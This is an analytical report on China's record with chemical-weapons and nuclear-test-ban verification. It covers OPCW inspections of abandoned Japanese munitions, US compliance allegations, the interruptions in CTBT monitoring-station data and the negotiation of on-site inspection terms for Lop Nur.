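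If the Chinese and OPCW counts are comparable, Japan destroyed about 270 items a month between May 2019 and March 2023, a period that includes the pandemic. The rate rose to about 2,200 a month over the next 18 months, after additional facilities at Haerbaling began operating in 2022.

Even the faster rate is probably too slow for the 2027 deadline. In 2019 the OPCW put the number of items at Haerbaling at about 330,000, including those already destroyed. If all 105,000 items destroyed by September 2024 had come from there, 225,000 would have remained, or more than eight years of work at that rate. The estimate may be far from the true number because buried shells can't be counted exactly.

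### Why Beijing wants these inspections

China uses the OPCW to put pressure on Japan over the delays. During the organisation's annual conference in November 2026, the Chinese delegation hosted an event on the subject for more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the Chinese side complained that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent from the year before while its defence spending rose.

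The Chinese ambassador to the OPCW, Shen Bo, gave Japan a "responsibility list" that called for a better attitude, more resources and faster action. The delegation also showed the conference a documentary film, according to *中方敦促日本尽快销毁在华遗弃化学武器* (邵, 2026). A day later, a Defence Ministry spokesperson warned that Japan's commitment could become an empty promise, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (蔺, 2026).

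These are Chinese accounts of Japan's performance, and OPCW officials have described it more mildly. After a visit to the sites in September 2024, the chairman of the Executive Council acknowledged both countries' commitment, and the Director-General commended their progress.

Beijing also wants the OPCW to do more to verify the destruction of abandoned Japanese weapons, whereas its 2023 position paper on industry asked for fewer repeat visits and less discretion for inspectors. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, told the Executive Council that the destruction required stronger monitoring and verification to make sure Japan honoured its obligations. In the same speech he criticised the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan and warned of Japanese "neo-militarism".

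China gains from each of these inspections and gives up almost nothing, because shells buried 80 years ago reveal nothing about the PLA's present forces. Japan pays for the destruction, dangerous munitions leave Chinese soil, and international staff document another country's failure to clean up. China also opens the sites to people it has no duty to admit. Global Times' *Japanese delegation shocked by hazards of chemical weapons left by invading army* describes how Japanese activists, journalists and lawyers toured a burial site at Mudanjiang.

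The 168 visits show that Chinese leaders have no blanket objection to foreign inspectors with recording equipment. They are a poor test of the view that secrecy follows from the political system, because these disused sites embarrass Japan and not the Party, and a government that was extremely secretive about its own army could still welcome every visit.

### American allegations about toxins and fentanyl

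In 2003 the United States alleged that China had an "advanced chemical weapons research and development program", but it has since softened its claims. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, published in April 2024, states that the United States cannot certify that China has met its obligations. The United States first reported this in 2021.

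The State Department's finding on China is based on Chinese research on toxins and on "pharmaceutical-based agents", which are drugs such as fentanyl that could incapacitate or kill people who inhale them. The finding is weaker than an accusation of cheating, though the department certified four other states, Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, as violating the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* says an earlier edition of the department's report failed to reach a conclusion on China.

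In the unclassified text, the State Department does not accuse China of hiding a stockpile or leaving a weapons plant out of its declarations, though it accuses Burma, Iran and Russia of incomplete or missing declarations. The department also produces a classified version, which may contain more about China.

The published evidence against China is limited. The U.S. State Department says that scientists at a Chinese military research institute have expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl since China made its first declarations in 1998. It also says that other Chinese organisations have conducted and directed military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. It does not name the institute or describe any weapon. For Iran, by contrast, it cites leaked documents on producing and testing prototype grenades that would spread an anaesthetic.

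Some of the evidence may still be secret. An American official told The Washington Times (2024) that the government had known about the marine toxin research for years before disclosing it in April 2024. The State Department's 2025 report also raised the toxin work under the BWC, noting that China's yearly reports leave out its marine toxin research. At the OPCW's conference in November 2024, Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, repeated the American concern about toxins and drugs, according to The Washington Times (2025).

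A violation would be difficult to prove even with good intelligence. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on Schedule 1, and saxitoxin occurs in shellfish. Whether a toxin or drug outside the schedules is legal depends on its purpose and quantity. A military doctor developing an antidote and a weapons designer might run the same early experiments.

In November 2023, American officials told their Chinese counterparts they were worried that China might develop fentanyl as an aerosol. The Chinese side replied that China does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, which does not address whether military scientists have studied it.

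China has also defended the legal right to use such chemicals. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but in 2021 OPCW members decided that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with that purpose. China objected, arguing in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria that states may choose their own law enforcement methods if the types and quantities of chemicals suit that purpose. This makes the American suspicion more reasonable, though governments often oppose new limits on activities they have no plans to undertake.

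China has generally denied that the United States has the right to judge it. In 2020, when the main dispute was over nuclear testing, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson quoted in The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons* accused the United States of "fabricating" issues and posing as a referee.

Shen said in March 2026 that China had received more than 540 industry inspections with "zero outstanding issue". Even if he is right, inspectors on routine visits to declared factories would not normally see toxin research in a military hospital or institute.

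China has opened one such institution to the OPCW, though not for an inspection. In 2019 the Director-General visited an OPCW-approved laboratory for analysing samples at the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The academy's dean, a major general, signed an agreement to broaden technical cooperation. Two years later the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on the academy. The visit shows that the PLA will receive international officials at an agreed place and time, which is much easier than admitting a team sent to investigate an accusation.

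### How a challenge inspection would start

Challenge inspections are meant to settle suspicions of this kind. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. In the request, the state must identify the site, explain its concern and name the treaty provision it thinks the other state has violated. The Director-General checks that the request is complete before notifying the accused state.

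The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, whereas an on-site inspection under the CTBT would need a vote in favour.

The Council has 41 members, so blocking a request takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If the United States accused China while both held seats, 39 members could vote, and the inspection would proceed if any nine of them voted against blocking it, abstained or stayed away.

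Western states, including the United States, hold ten seats, so America's allies could by themselves prevent the request from being blocked if they all agreed. China would need support from well beyond its usual partners to block it. At a conference of all members in 2018, only 23 other states joined China in voting against a decision on chemical weapons use.

### China's position and what remains untested

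China's main concern was that challenge inspections would be abused, judging by the declarations it attached to the treaty. When it signed in January 1993, it stated that members should not abuse these inspections in ways that harmed security interests unrelated to chemical weapons, and that abuse would discourage states from joining. When it ratified the treaty in 1997, it added that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification that endangered its sovereignty and security.

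China's first declaration came months before the Yinhe affair, so the affair cannot have caused China's objection, although it probably strengthened it. The final text addressed some of China's concern by allowing managed access, a vote to block an inspection, and the possibility of charging an abusive accuser for the costs. By joining, China accepted very intrusive inspection on paper.

It is less clear whether Beijing would accept such an inspection in practice. China might admit a team to a military base and use managed access honestly, or keep the inspectors outside for the full 108 hours and then shroud most of what they came to see. It might also refuse entry, which would breach the treaty. The hundreds of routine factory inspections are little help in predicting which of these is most likely.

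China is not responsible for the lack of a challenge inspection. The U.S. State Department says Washington prefers to try diplomacy first in most cases but does not rule out a challenge inspection later. In November 2023, the United States raised its concerns with Chinese officials at the OPCW conference and in separate talks in Washington.

An accuser has good reasons to hesitate. A search for fentanyl research, for example, might find small quantities of the drug, which is a common anaesthetic, and some equipment for studying aerosols. Both have legitimate uses in medicine and in protection against attack. Inspectors would need something more specific, such as a munition, a large unexplained stock or records of tests with a delivery device. If they found none, Beijing could claim to have been cleared, and the United States might have exposed an intelligence source for nothing.

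China might also retaliate with a request to inspect an American military laboratory. Reluctance to set that precedent would explain why governments have not used the procedure even when they accuse others of serious violations.

### Naming the users of chemical weapons

China also opposes letting the OPCW decide who carried out a chemical attack. It voted against the 2018 decision that led to the Investigation and Identification Team, which tries to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and against OPCW decisions on Syria in July 2020 and April 2021. From 2018 it also voted against the organisation's budget five years in a row because the budget paid for this work.

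China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the team has no basis in the treaty and is neither objective nor impartial. In March 2026 Shen made the same legal objection to the OPCW's Office of Special Missions and opposed making attribution a permanent function.

A serious argument for this position is that a technical body risks losing the trust of members who need to let its inspectors in if it names attackers. Chemists can establish from samples that someone used sarin, and other laboratories can repeat the analysis, but identifying the attacker may depend on flight records, witnesses and intelligence from governments that have taken sides in the war.

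On the other hand, a ban on chemical weapons has little force if the OPCW can confirm an attack but is not allowed to say who was responsible. The accused government can then deny responsibility, and its allies on the Council can block any response. China's legal argument was also politically convenient, because its votes protected Syria and Syria's ally Russia.

China objects to an international staff that can pronounce a government guilty. Its demands on Japan are consistent with this objection, because Japan has accepted responsibility for the abandoned weapons and no one has to determine who was responsible. China also kept admitting OPCW inspectors throughout the years it voted against the budget. The CTBT gives its Secretariat no power to pronounce guilt, so the objection cannot explain the gaps in China's monitoring station data.

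## Delays and interruptions in China's monitoring station data

China signed the CTBT in September 1996 but sent no monitoring station data to Vienna until January 2014. It had at least one working station years before then, so the delay was largely a choice. All its certified stations stopped transmitting for part of 2018 and 2019, which looks more like bargaining over contracts than an attempt to hide a nuclear test. Certification has been slow since then, probably because it is a low priority for Beijing.

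### Seventeen years without data

By August 2013, more than 280 of the 337 planned IMS facilities were sending data to Vienna, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to share blast detection data with Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation*, but none of those facilities was in China.

Slow construction was common in many countries, but it cannot account for all of China's delay, because China had a working instrument almost three years before it sent any data to Vienna. The radionuclide station at Lanzhou, in north-western China, detected radioactivity from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. The CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) describes a ceremony five years later at which the station's operator recalled the detection and said the readings had helped to inform local people.

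A former CTBTO analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post pointed out that Beijing had no legal duty to share the readings. The newspaper described China as "especially leery" of providing radionuclide data over the previous decade, but the analyst said the Chinese had now "come around".

Lassina Zerbo became Executive Secretary of the CTBTO in August 2013 and visited China within days. He met Zhang Yulin, a deputy minister of defence, and they agreed that China would begin sending data for testing and evaluation, the first formal step towards certification. Chinese station managers received technical training in September. Data began to arrive on 1 January 2014, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014).

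Xu Guangyu, a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, gave the newspaper two possible motives. Better monitoring would help constrain North Korea, which had carried out its third nuclear test that February, and a more active China could put pressure on the United States to ratify the treaty. The first motive fits the timing better, since China could have pressed the United States at any point in the previous decade. But China had not responded this way to North Korea's first two tests, and Xu was not speaking for the government.

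The armed forces seem to have influenced the release of the data, although civilian agencies run the stations. Zerbo met Zhang again when he returned in January 2018, according to the CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*. Zhang was by then a lieutenant general and a vice-director of the military department that oversees weapons development. Another vice-director of that department, General Feng Danyu, had received Zerbo in 2016. Judging by who attended these meetings, military caution is a plausible reason for the long delay.

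### Certification and the status of the 12 facilities

China is due to host 11 stations and one laboratory. Their status in August 2026, shown below, comes from the CTBTO's *Country Profiles*. The 2017 dates come from *2017* (2017), a CTBTO news release on that year's certifications.

| Facility | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou (RN21) | Radionuclide | Certified, December 2016 |
| Guangzhou (RN22) | Radionuclide | Certified, 13 September 2017 |
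| Hailar (PS12) | Primary seismic | Certified, 27 November 2017 |
| Lanzhou (PS13) | Primary seismic | Certified, 27 November 2017 |
| Beijing (RN20) | Radionuclide | Certified, 8 December 2017 |
| Kunming (IS16) | Infrasound | Certified, 2025 |
| Xi'an (AS23) | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification under way |
| Sheshan, Shanghai (AS22) | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification under way |
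| Baijiatuan, Beijing (AS20) | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| Kunming (AS21) | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| Beijing (IS15) | Infrasound | Under construction |
| Beijing (RL6) | Radionuclide laboratory | Planned |

The first certification of a Chinese station came almost three years after data began to flow, and four more followed within three months in late 2017. In January 2018 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told Zerbo that China would certify further stations, but the next certification came more than seven years later.

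That certificate was for the Kunming infrasound station, which the CTBTO had once expected China to install in 2014. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, presented it during a visit in October 2025, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). On the same trip, he attended the launch of certification work on the auxiliary seismic stations in Xi'an and Shanghai. The pandemic explains part of the gap, but not the two years before it or the years after China reopened.

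The four auxiliary seismic stations have gone the longest without certification. In January 2014 the CTBTO wrote that every Chinese station except the Beijing infrasound station would be complete once Kunming was installed. By August 2026 the auxiliary stations had therefore stood uncertified for more than 12 years.

China has also not signed a facility agreement, in which a host state recognises the CTBTO's legal rights on its territory. The country profile lists the agreement as "to be concluded". These agreements exempt the CTBTO from taxes and customs duties and grant it the usual immunities of an international organisation. Without them, upkeep can be expensive and slow, and the network loses data as a result, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020).

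CTBTO-supported work has continued in China without an agreement. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists maintenance or recovery visits to the radionuclide stations at Lanzhou and Guangzhou, and projects to renew equipment at both primary seismic stations. It also shows that China was among the 39 of 89 host states that had not signed an agreement. The number of host states that had signed rose by only one between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025.

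### What each type of sensor could reveal

If Beijing's main worry were exposure, it should have been most reluctant to connect the stations that could reveal most about China.

The primary seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou each have nine sensors spread over an area, which helps analysts locate the source of a signal. The stations record earthquakes and explosions in China and neighbouring countries, and the CTBTO said they closed an important gap in its coverage of the region. The auxiliary stations make similar measurements.

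These stations add less to the monitoring of China's test site at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang, than their location suggests. Lanzhou is roughly 1,400 kilometres from the site, and Hailar is about 2,500. Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, also hosts IMS stations. The Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that an American official relied on readings from Kazakhstan when he accused China of conducting a small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. Disconnecting the Chinese seismic stations would therefore not have hidden the site from the treaty organization in Vienna.

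Infrasound stations can pick up rocket launches as well as explosions, but other governments can usually see launches by satellite anyway. China hosts no hydroacoustic stations.

Radionuclide stations are potentially the most revealing, because only they can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese research institute JIIA, noted that nobody had announced detecting radioactive traces from the alleged test in June 2020.

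The traces may also contain information about the bomb. After North Korea's test in February 2013, the US military and others could not tell whether the device had used plutonium or uranium, because detectors had picked up too little radioactive xenon. A larger sample might have shown which it was. China's military could reasonably worry that such a sample from a Chinese test would help foreigners study its warheads.

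China may also have a civilian reason for caution, because the instruments that would detect a test can also detect a reactor accident, as Lanzhou's detection of Fukushima showed. If a Chinese nuclear plant leaked, foreign governments could learn of it from the test ban treaty organization in Vienna before the Chinese government had decided what to tell the public. The South China Morning Post did not explain China's reluctance, so the military and civilian reasons are both guesses. They fit, respectively, the views that secrecy follows from military weakness and that it follows from the political system.

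The order of certification fits neither reason well. Winds at Lop Nur's latitude blow mostly from west to east, which often puts Lanzhou downwind of the test site. A government worried about exposing a test should have held the Lanzhou station back, but it was the first one China had certified. The auxiliary seismic stations, which reveal much less, have still not been certified.

Lanzhou's data may reveal less than the station's position suggests, because the station may not be able to detect noble gases such as xenon. The CTBTO says two of China's three radionuclide stations can, but its announcement did not name them. Gases escape from a sealed underground explosion more easily than particles do, so a station that collects only particles could miss a well-contained test.

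### Two accounts of the 2018–2019 interruption

In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data from the monitoring stations" in a summary of its yearly report on arms control compliance, according to Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. The full report, published that June, used stronger language, describing China as "frequently blocking" the data and treating this as part of a wider lack of openness about nuclear testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

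Fox Business also reported a different explanation from a CTBTO spokeswoman. She said data from all certified Chinese stations stopped in 2018, after testing, evaluation and certification were complete, while the CTBTO and the Chinese operators negotiated contracts for the next phase. The negotiations ended in August 2019, and all five stations resumed transmission. Transmission was virtually uninterrupted from September 2019 to April 2020.

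The Chinese government offered no explanation of its own. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian as saying that China supported the treaty and had made an important contribution to the CTBTO's work. Zhao then criticised Washington for refusing to seek ratification, but did not mention the missing data in the quoted reply.

The American and CTBTO accounts agree that the data stopped. They differ over the reason, and the evidence is mixed.

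#### The dates

The CTBTO did not name the month the data stopped, but the interruption must have lasted at least seven months and could have lasted almost 20. The last of the five certificates dates from 8 December 2017, which fits the CTBTO's account of a break between certification and the next contracts.

But certification did not automatically stop the data. The CTBTO certified Lanzhou's radionuclide station in December 2016, and by its account that station stopped sending data in 2018, along with the others. The five stations also belong to several bodies. The earthquake agency's Institute of Geophysics worked with the CTBTO on the two seismic stations, while health offices in Gansu province and Beijing and a radiation monitoring centre in Guangdong run the other three. Equipment failure would not stop all five at once, so either one authority decided for all of them or a single set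 of negotiations covered them all.

The best evidence for concealment is that the data stopped in 2018, the same year as the suspected tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes an August 2019 US State Department report that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". A government hiding small tests might also prefer a long interruption, because foreign analysts could tell from a gap of a few days exactly when to look.

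However, the phrase "tests or experiments" could include experiments that the treaty allows, and Liang notes that the 2019 report did not find a violation. Foreign stations kept recording throughout the interruption. The United States later alleged that China had conducted a test in June 2020, about ten months after the data had resumed. If China had cut the data in 2018 to hide tests, it would have had the same reason to do so in 2020, but Liang's account of the American accusation mentions no interruption at that time.

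American pressure is also unlikely to explain the resumption. The State Department released its report on 22 August 2019 (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*), the same month the contract talks ended, so negotiations with several Chinese operators would have been well advanced by then. The data also resumed during a trade war between the two countries, when Beijing had little reason to do Washington a favour.

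#### The contracts

Post-certification contracts, a normal part of the system, pay a station's operator a fixed sum to run and maintain it, and the operator sends the CTBTO a monthly report. In 2019 the CTBTO spent $19.6 million on such work at 181 facilities, an average of about $108,000 each. At that rate China's five stations would have received around $540,000 a year. That is trivial for the Chinese state but could matter a great deal to a provincial health office that has to staff a station every day.

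A dispute over such terms is therefore plausible, but a station can send data without such a contract. At the end of 2019 the CTBTO had 300 certified facilities, but its spending on these contracts covered only 181. Many of the others were auxiliary seismic stations, whose hosts pay their own running costs. China could have paid its operators itself and continued transmitting during the talks.

Bargaining explains this better than concealment or routine procedure does. The CTBTO wanted the data, and China withheld it until the two sides agreed on terms. In that sense "blocking" is a fair description, although the published evidence does not support the motive that Washington implied. Perhaps nobody in Beijing planned to use the data as leverage, and officials simply would not authorise transmission without a signed contract.

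Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, describes the interruptions as part of the normal process of certifying stations. The CTBTO's own explanation is less generous to China, since the organization says the interruption came after certification was complete. The interruption would have been normal only if other countries' stations also stopped transmitting while their operators negotiated.

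#### The CTBTO's annual reports

The CTBTO's annual report for 2019 does little to settle the dispute. Its passage on post-certification contracts names no country, and another passage treats long-running data problems at four facilities as a maintenance matter. The report also lists high data availability among the year's achievements, which is compatible with a Chinese interruption because five stations are less than 2 per cent of the planned network.

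The report confirms two parts of the spokeswoman's account, that contracts of the kind she described exist and that missing legal arrangements between the CTBTO and a host can reduce the flow of data. But the CTBTO depends on the goodwill of the states that host its stations, so it also had a reason to describe the interruption politely.

The Trump administration had its own reasons to present the interruption in the worst light. It was trying to draw China into nuclear arms talks, and some former officials told reporters that it seemed more interested in scoring points than in resolving disputes. The State Department dropped the charge from its 2021 report, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The omission does not amount to a retraction, since the administration had changed and the new report covered 2020, after transmission had resumed.

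Station records could show which account is closer to the truth, and the IDC knows the day each station stopped sending data. If the five stopped as separate testing arrangements expired, that would support the CTBTO's account, whereas a single cut-off shortly before unusual activity at Lop Nur would support Washington's. It would also help to know whether the instruments kept recording and whether China later supplied the missing readings, because a government hiding a test would be unlikely to hand them over.

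### How China compares with other hosts

IMS stations are often finished late, including in democracies that have ratified the treaty. France finished installing one of its infrasound stations only in 2019. That year the CTBTO also certified an infrasound station in Argentina and a laboratory in South Africa. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but completed its part of the network, the second largest of any country, only in December 2023, according to a collection of research papers published by the CTBTO.

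China still has a smaller share of certified stations than other hosts taken together. The following figures, from the CTBTO, leave out laboratories.

| | Planned stations | Certified by the end of 2025 | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| All other hosts | 310 | 287 | 93% |

Most of this difference comes from the auxiliary seismic stations. At the end of 2025, only seven such stations in the world had been installed but not certified, and four of them were in China. If those four were certified, 10 of China's 11 stations would be, or 91 per cent, close to the rate elsewhere. Low priority and a lack of money are more likely reasons for the delay than secrecy, since hosts have to pay most of the running costs and there seems to be little about these stations worth hiding.

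A gap in a station's data is not suspicious in itself, because stations in other countries also stop working. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing, including China's Guangzhou station and stations in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. A CTBTO hydroacoustic installation on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, needed a new section of undersea cable, and the repair was finished only in 2026, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026).

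The Chinese record is nonetheless unusual in two ways. In 2013 none of China's facilities were transmitting, although several already existed and most of the facilities planned worldwide were transmitting. In 2018 all of China's certified stations stopped transmitting at the same time over contracts, whereas the urgent purchases of 2025 were for equipment at particular stations. China's slow certification since 2018 is more similar to what has happened in other countries.

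### Has China become more open as it has grown stronger?

China has shared more data as its military has grown. It had no certified stations in 2013, five at the end of 2017 and six in 2025, while by Wu's estimates its nuclear arsenal more than doubled between 2015 and 2025. This is consistent with the idea that military weakness leads to secrecy.

The timing fits the weakness view less well. China agreed to share data and obtained five of its six station certificates before most of that growth in its arsenal, and only one more station was certified while the arsenal grew fastest. The weakness view also implies that China would have shared harmless data early, but its seismic stations stayed disconnected for as long as its radionuclide stations did.

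A claim by Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, supports the weakness view. He said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada test site, according to the Tribune Chronicle. If he is right, China restricts monitoring most where sensors could reveal the most about its weapons.

The political-system view explains the first 17 years fairly well, since Beijing withheld every kind of data during that time. It explains the period after 2013 less well, because the stations began transmitting even though the Communist Party did not loosen its control of information and by most accounts tightened it.

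The view that Beijing judges inspection by its terms fits the changes best, though the terms that mattered seem to have been practical. The CTBT had equal rules that China had helped to write, yet China sent no data before 2014. American ratification was not necessary, because China now sends data even though the United States still has not ratified the treaty. China began sending data after a visit from the head of the CTBTO, an agreement with a defence official and training for station managers. It resumed once the station operators had contracts.

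Anyone can select such terms after the event, so this explanation needs a test. If contracts and money explain the interruptions, future ones should start when agreements expire or the CTBTO's budget is cut, and end when the two sides settle. If China interrupts data to protect its weapons programme, the gaps should coincide with activity at Lop Nur and mainly affect the stations best placed to detect it. The IDC's records of daily transmission from each Chinese station would show which pattern has been more common since 2014.

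## On-site inspection and the dispute over the Lop Nur test site

China has not yet had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors search a sensitive military site on a rival's accusation. In the test ban negotiations, it accepted such searches in principle but fought to make them hard to start. The United States has since accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. The public evidence for the accusation is inconclusive, and no one can request an inspection under the test ban treaty because the treaty is not in force.

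### What China asked for in 1994–1996

Zou Yunhua, a Chinese arms control specialist, writes in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* that late in the talks Beijing held firm on the risk that other states would abuse on-site inspections and on the terms for entry into force. China wanted the treaty to take effect only after every state thought able to test nuclear weapons had joined, meaning the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan.

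The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, because some traces of an explosion fade within days. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspection to be a rare last resort. The Chinese positions below come from *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a researcher who followed the talks in Geneva. The treaty's terms come from that book and the Federation of American Scientists.

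| Issue | China's position | The treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the accused state | Mandatory, lasting up to three days | Encouraged, but not required before a request |
| Time before inspectors arrive | Up to three weeks to consider and prepare, after any consultation | About a week from the request |
| Grounds for a request | No national technical means | Monitoring data, national technical means, or both |
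| Approval | Two thirds of the Executive Council | 30 of 51 members |
| Continuing after the first phase | Another two-thirds vote | Automatic, unless a majority votes to stop |
| Length | 15 days, then up to 30 more | 60 days, then up to 70 more |

China lost most of these points but still signed. It did obtain some protection. An inspected state may shield sensitive facilities unrelated to the treaty, and the Council may penalise a government that makes a frivolous or abusive request. According to Zou, China was not entirely satisfied with the text but considered it the best result available.

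Agreeing to inspection also carried fairly little risk for China. Under the entry-into-force rule, the inspection system cannot start until every listed state ratifies the treaty, so Beijing could sign and reasonably expect years to pass before anyone asked to search Lop Nur.

### The objection to American intelligence

The United States wanted any kind of information to count as grounds for requesting an inspection. It cited Iraq's nuclear programme, whose extent became clear only in 1991, as proof that a multilateral system could miss a great deal. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means altogether, and both claimed to have been victims of false American intelligence. China was presumably referring to the 1993 search of the Yinhe.

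Chinese negotiators called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". In September 1995 China said that it would not accept an inspection triggered by information gathered by those means.

China proposed instead that the treaty organisation have its own satellites, paid for by all members, along with sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Shared satellites would have reduced the members' dependence on American ones. But most delegations thought the satellites far too expensive, and only Pakistan supported them.

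Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the final stage of the talks, allowed the use of national technical means if it was consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. According to Johnson, negotiators understood this phrase to rule out espionage. Ramaker also recorded that verification would rest on objective information and respect members' sovereignty. China accepted this, although it had not obtained the exclusion it wanted.

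Countries with open political systems also feared spying. Israel worried that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona, and it wanted inspections to require a long consultation and a two-thirds vote. The United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the chemical weapons treaty in 1984, then retreated after the Soviet Union accepted them. China gave guarded approval to the weaker proposal the United States made in 1991.

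### Thirty votes

By May 1996 the main remaining question was how many Council members had to approve an inspection. Ramaker proposed a simple majority, or 26 of the 51 members. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, replied that launching an inspection was a matter of substance and needed at least two thirds, or 34. He called this a "make or break" issue and said China could not sign unless the text changed.

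Sha insisted on settling the matter directly with the United States. He had already learned that Britain, France and Russia would accept three fifths, and he offered that as a compromise. American negotiators did not think much of China's fear that the United States and its allies would outvote it, but they did not want China to walk away as India had done. The two sides agreed on 30 votes, halfway between their starting positions. This was the only substantive change to Ramaker's text of 28 June.

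Sha's threat raised the requirement by four votes. But the exact number had less effect than the decision to require a vote to approve an inspection, rather than a vote to stop one as under the CWC.

| | CWC challenge inspection | CTBT on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council fails to agree | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes required | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
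| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the accuser | Helps the accused |

Under the CTBT, an inspection cannot go ahead if 22 members of the Executive Council do not vote for it. This rule would matter a great deal in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, because many governments would prefer not to take sides.

The allocation of Council seats by region makes it harder still for an accuser to get an inspection approved. North America and Western Europe have ten seats and Eastern Europe has seven. Even if all 17 members supported the United States, it would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The evidence would have to persuade governments that have no stake in the dispute and, in many cases, have close trade ties with China.

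China could not, however, veto an inspection of Lop Nur. If 30 members approved one, the treaty would oblige China to let the team in. Beijing therefore agreed that it could be outvoted on access to its most sensitive test site, a real concession even if it expected that the vote would never take place.

### A monitoring station near the border

China also resisted closer permanent monitoring of Lop Nur. In January 1996, when most delegations thought the monitoring network was settled, Russia proposed four more seismic and radionuclide stations near the nuclear powers' main test sites. Russia was mostly concerned about the American site in Nevada, but China, according to Johnson, objected most strongly. Its delegation argued that existing plans covered Lop Nur more closely than the global average and that verification should treat all countries equally.

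Johnson finds the equality argument unconvincing because nuclear powers are better able than other states to conduct and conceal a test. The United States worked out a compromise that avoided asking China for a new station. Negotiators moved one planned American station from California to Nevada. They also upgraded a station in Kazakhstan and moved it towards the Chinese border, closer to Lop Nur, which did not require explicit Chinese agreement.

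The Kazakh station was probably PS23, which recorded the disputed event in June 2020. If so, the main public evidence against China comes from a station that negotiators placed outside the country partly because China objected to closer monitoring.

China also resisted detectors for radioactive noble gases. Chinese experts argued that the detectors would be expensive and would detect underground tests only if they were very close to the explosion. They suggested looking for the gases during on-site inspections instead, and noted that xenon-133 would disappear after about two weeks. In the final bargaining, China accepted noble gas detectors at 40 of the 80 planned radionuclide stations.

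### The inspection exercise proposed in 1998

Two years after the signing, the United States suggested that American and Chinese specialists rehearse an inspection together. Filarowski (1998) presented the idea in *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*, a paper for an arms control seminar in Shanghai. The paper describes the exercises only as a proposal, which the United States would pursue if time allowed.

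The exercise would have taken place around a table, without real instruments. A control team would invent an event that might or might not be a secret nuclear test, and hide it among misleading data from other activities. A second team, playing the inspectors, would spend several days deciding where to search within an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, choosing techniques, and negotiating access with people playing the inspected state.

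The United States had held such an exercise on its own and was preparing one with Russia. The Russian version had two scenarios, and each country was to inspect the other in one. The United States proposed a single scenario for the exercise with China, with specialists from both countries on each team so that they could settle their differences as they worked. The control team would come from the American nuclear laboratories and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, a Chinese institute involved in nuclear weapons research.

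The solo American exercise had already shown that the planned equipment list allowed too few seismic stations and too few detectors for identifying radioactive materials. Filarowski also mentions the need to understand how an inspection would affect American defence and nuclear installations, so both governments had secrets to protect.

A joint exercise would have shown Chinese weapons scientists which questions inspectors ask and how much protection managed access gives a site. But the Belgrade embassy bombing interrupted American-Chinese non-proliferation talks about six months after the seminar.

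### From concern to accusation

The United States first raised "concerns" about Lop Nur in its August 2019 compliance report. According to The Diplomat's *What’s Behind US ‘Concerns’ About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing?*, the next year's report was more specific, citing extensive digging, chambers built to contain explosions, possible preparations to operate the site all year, and the interruption of Chinese monitoring data.

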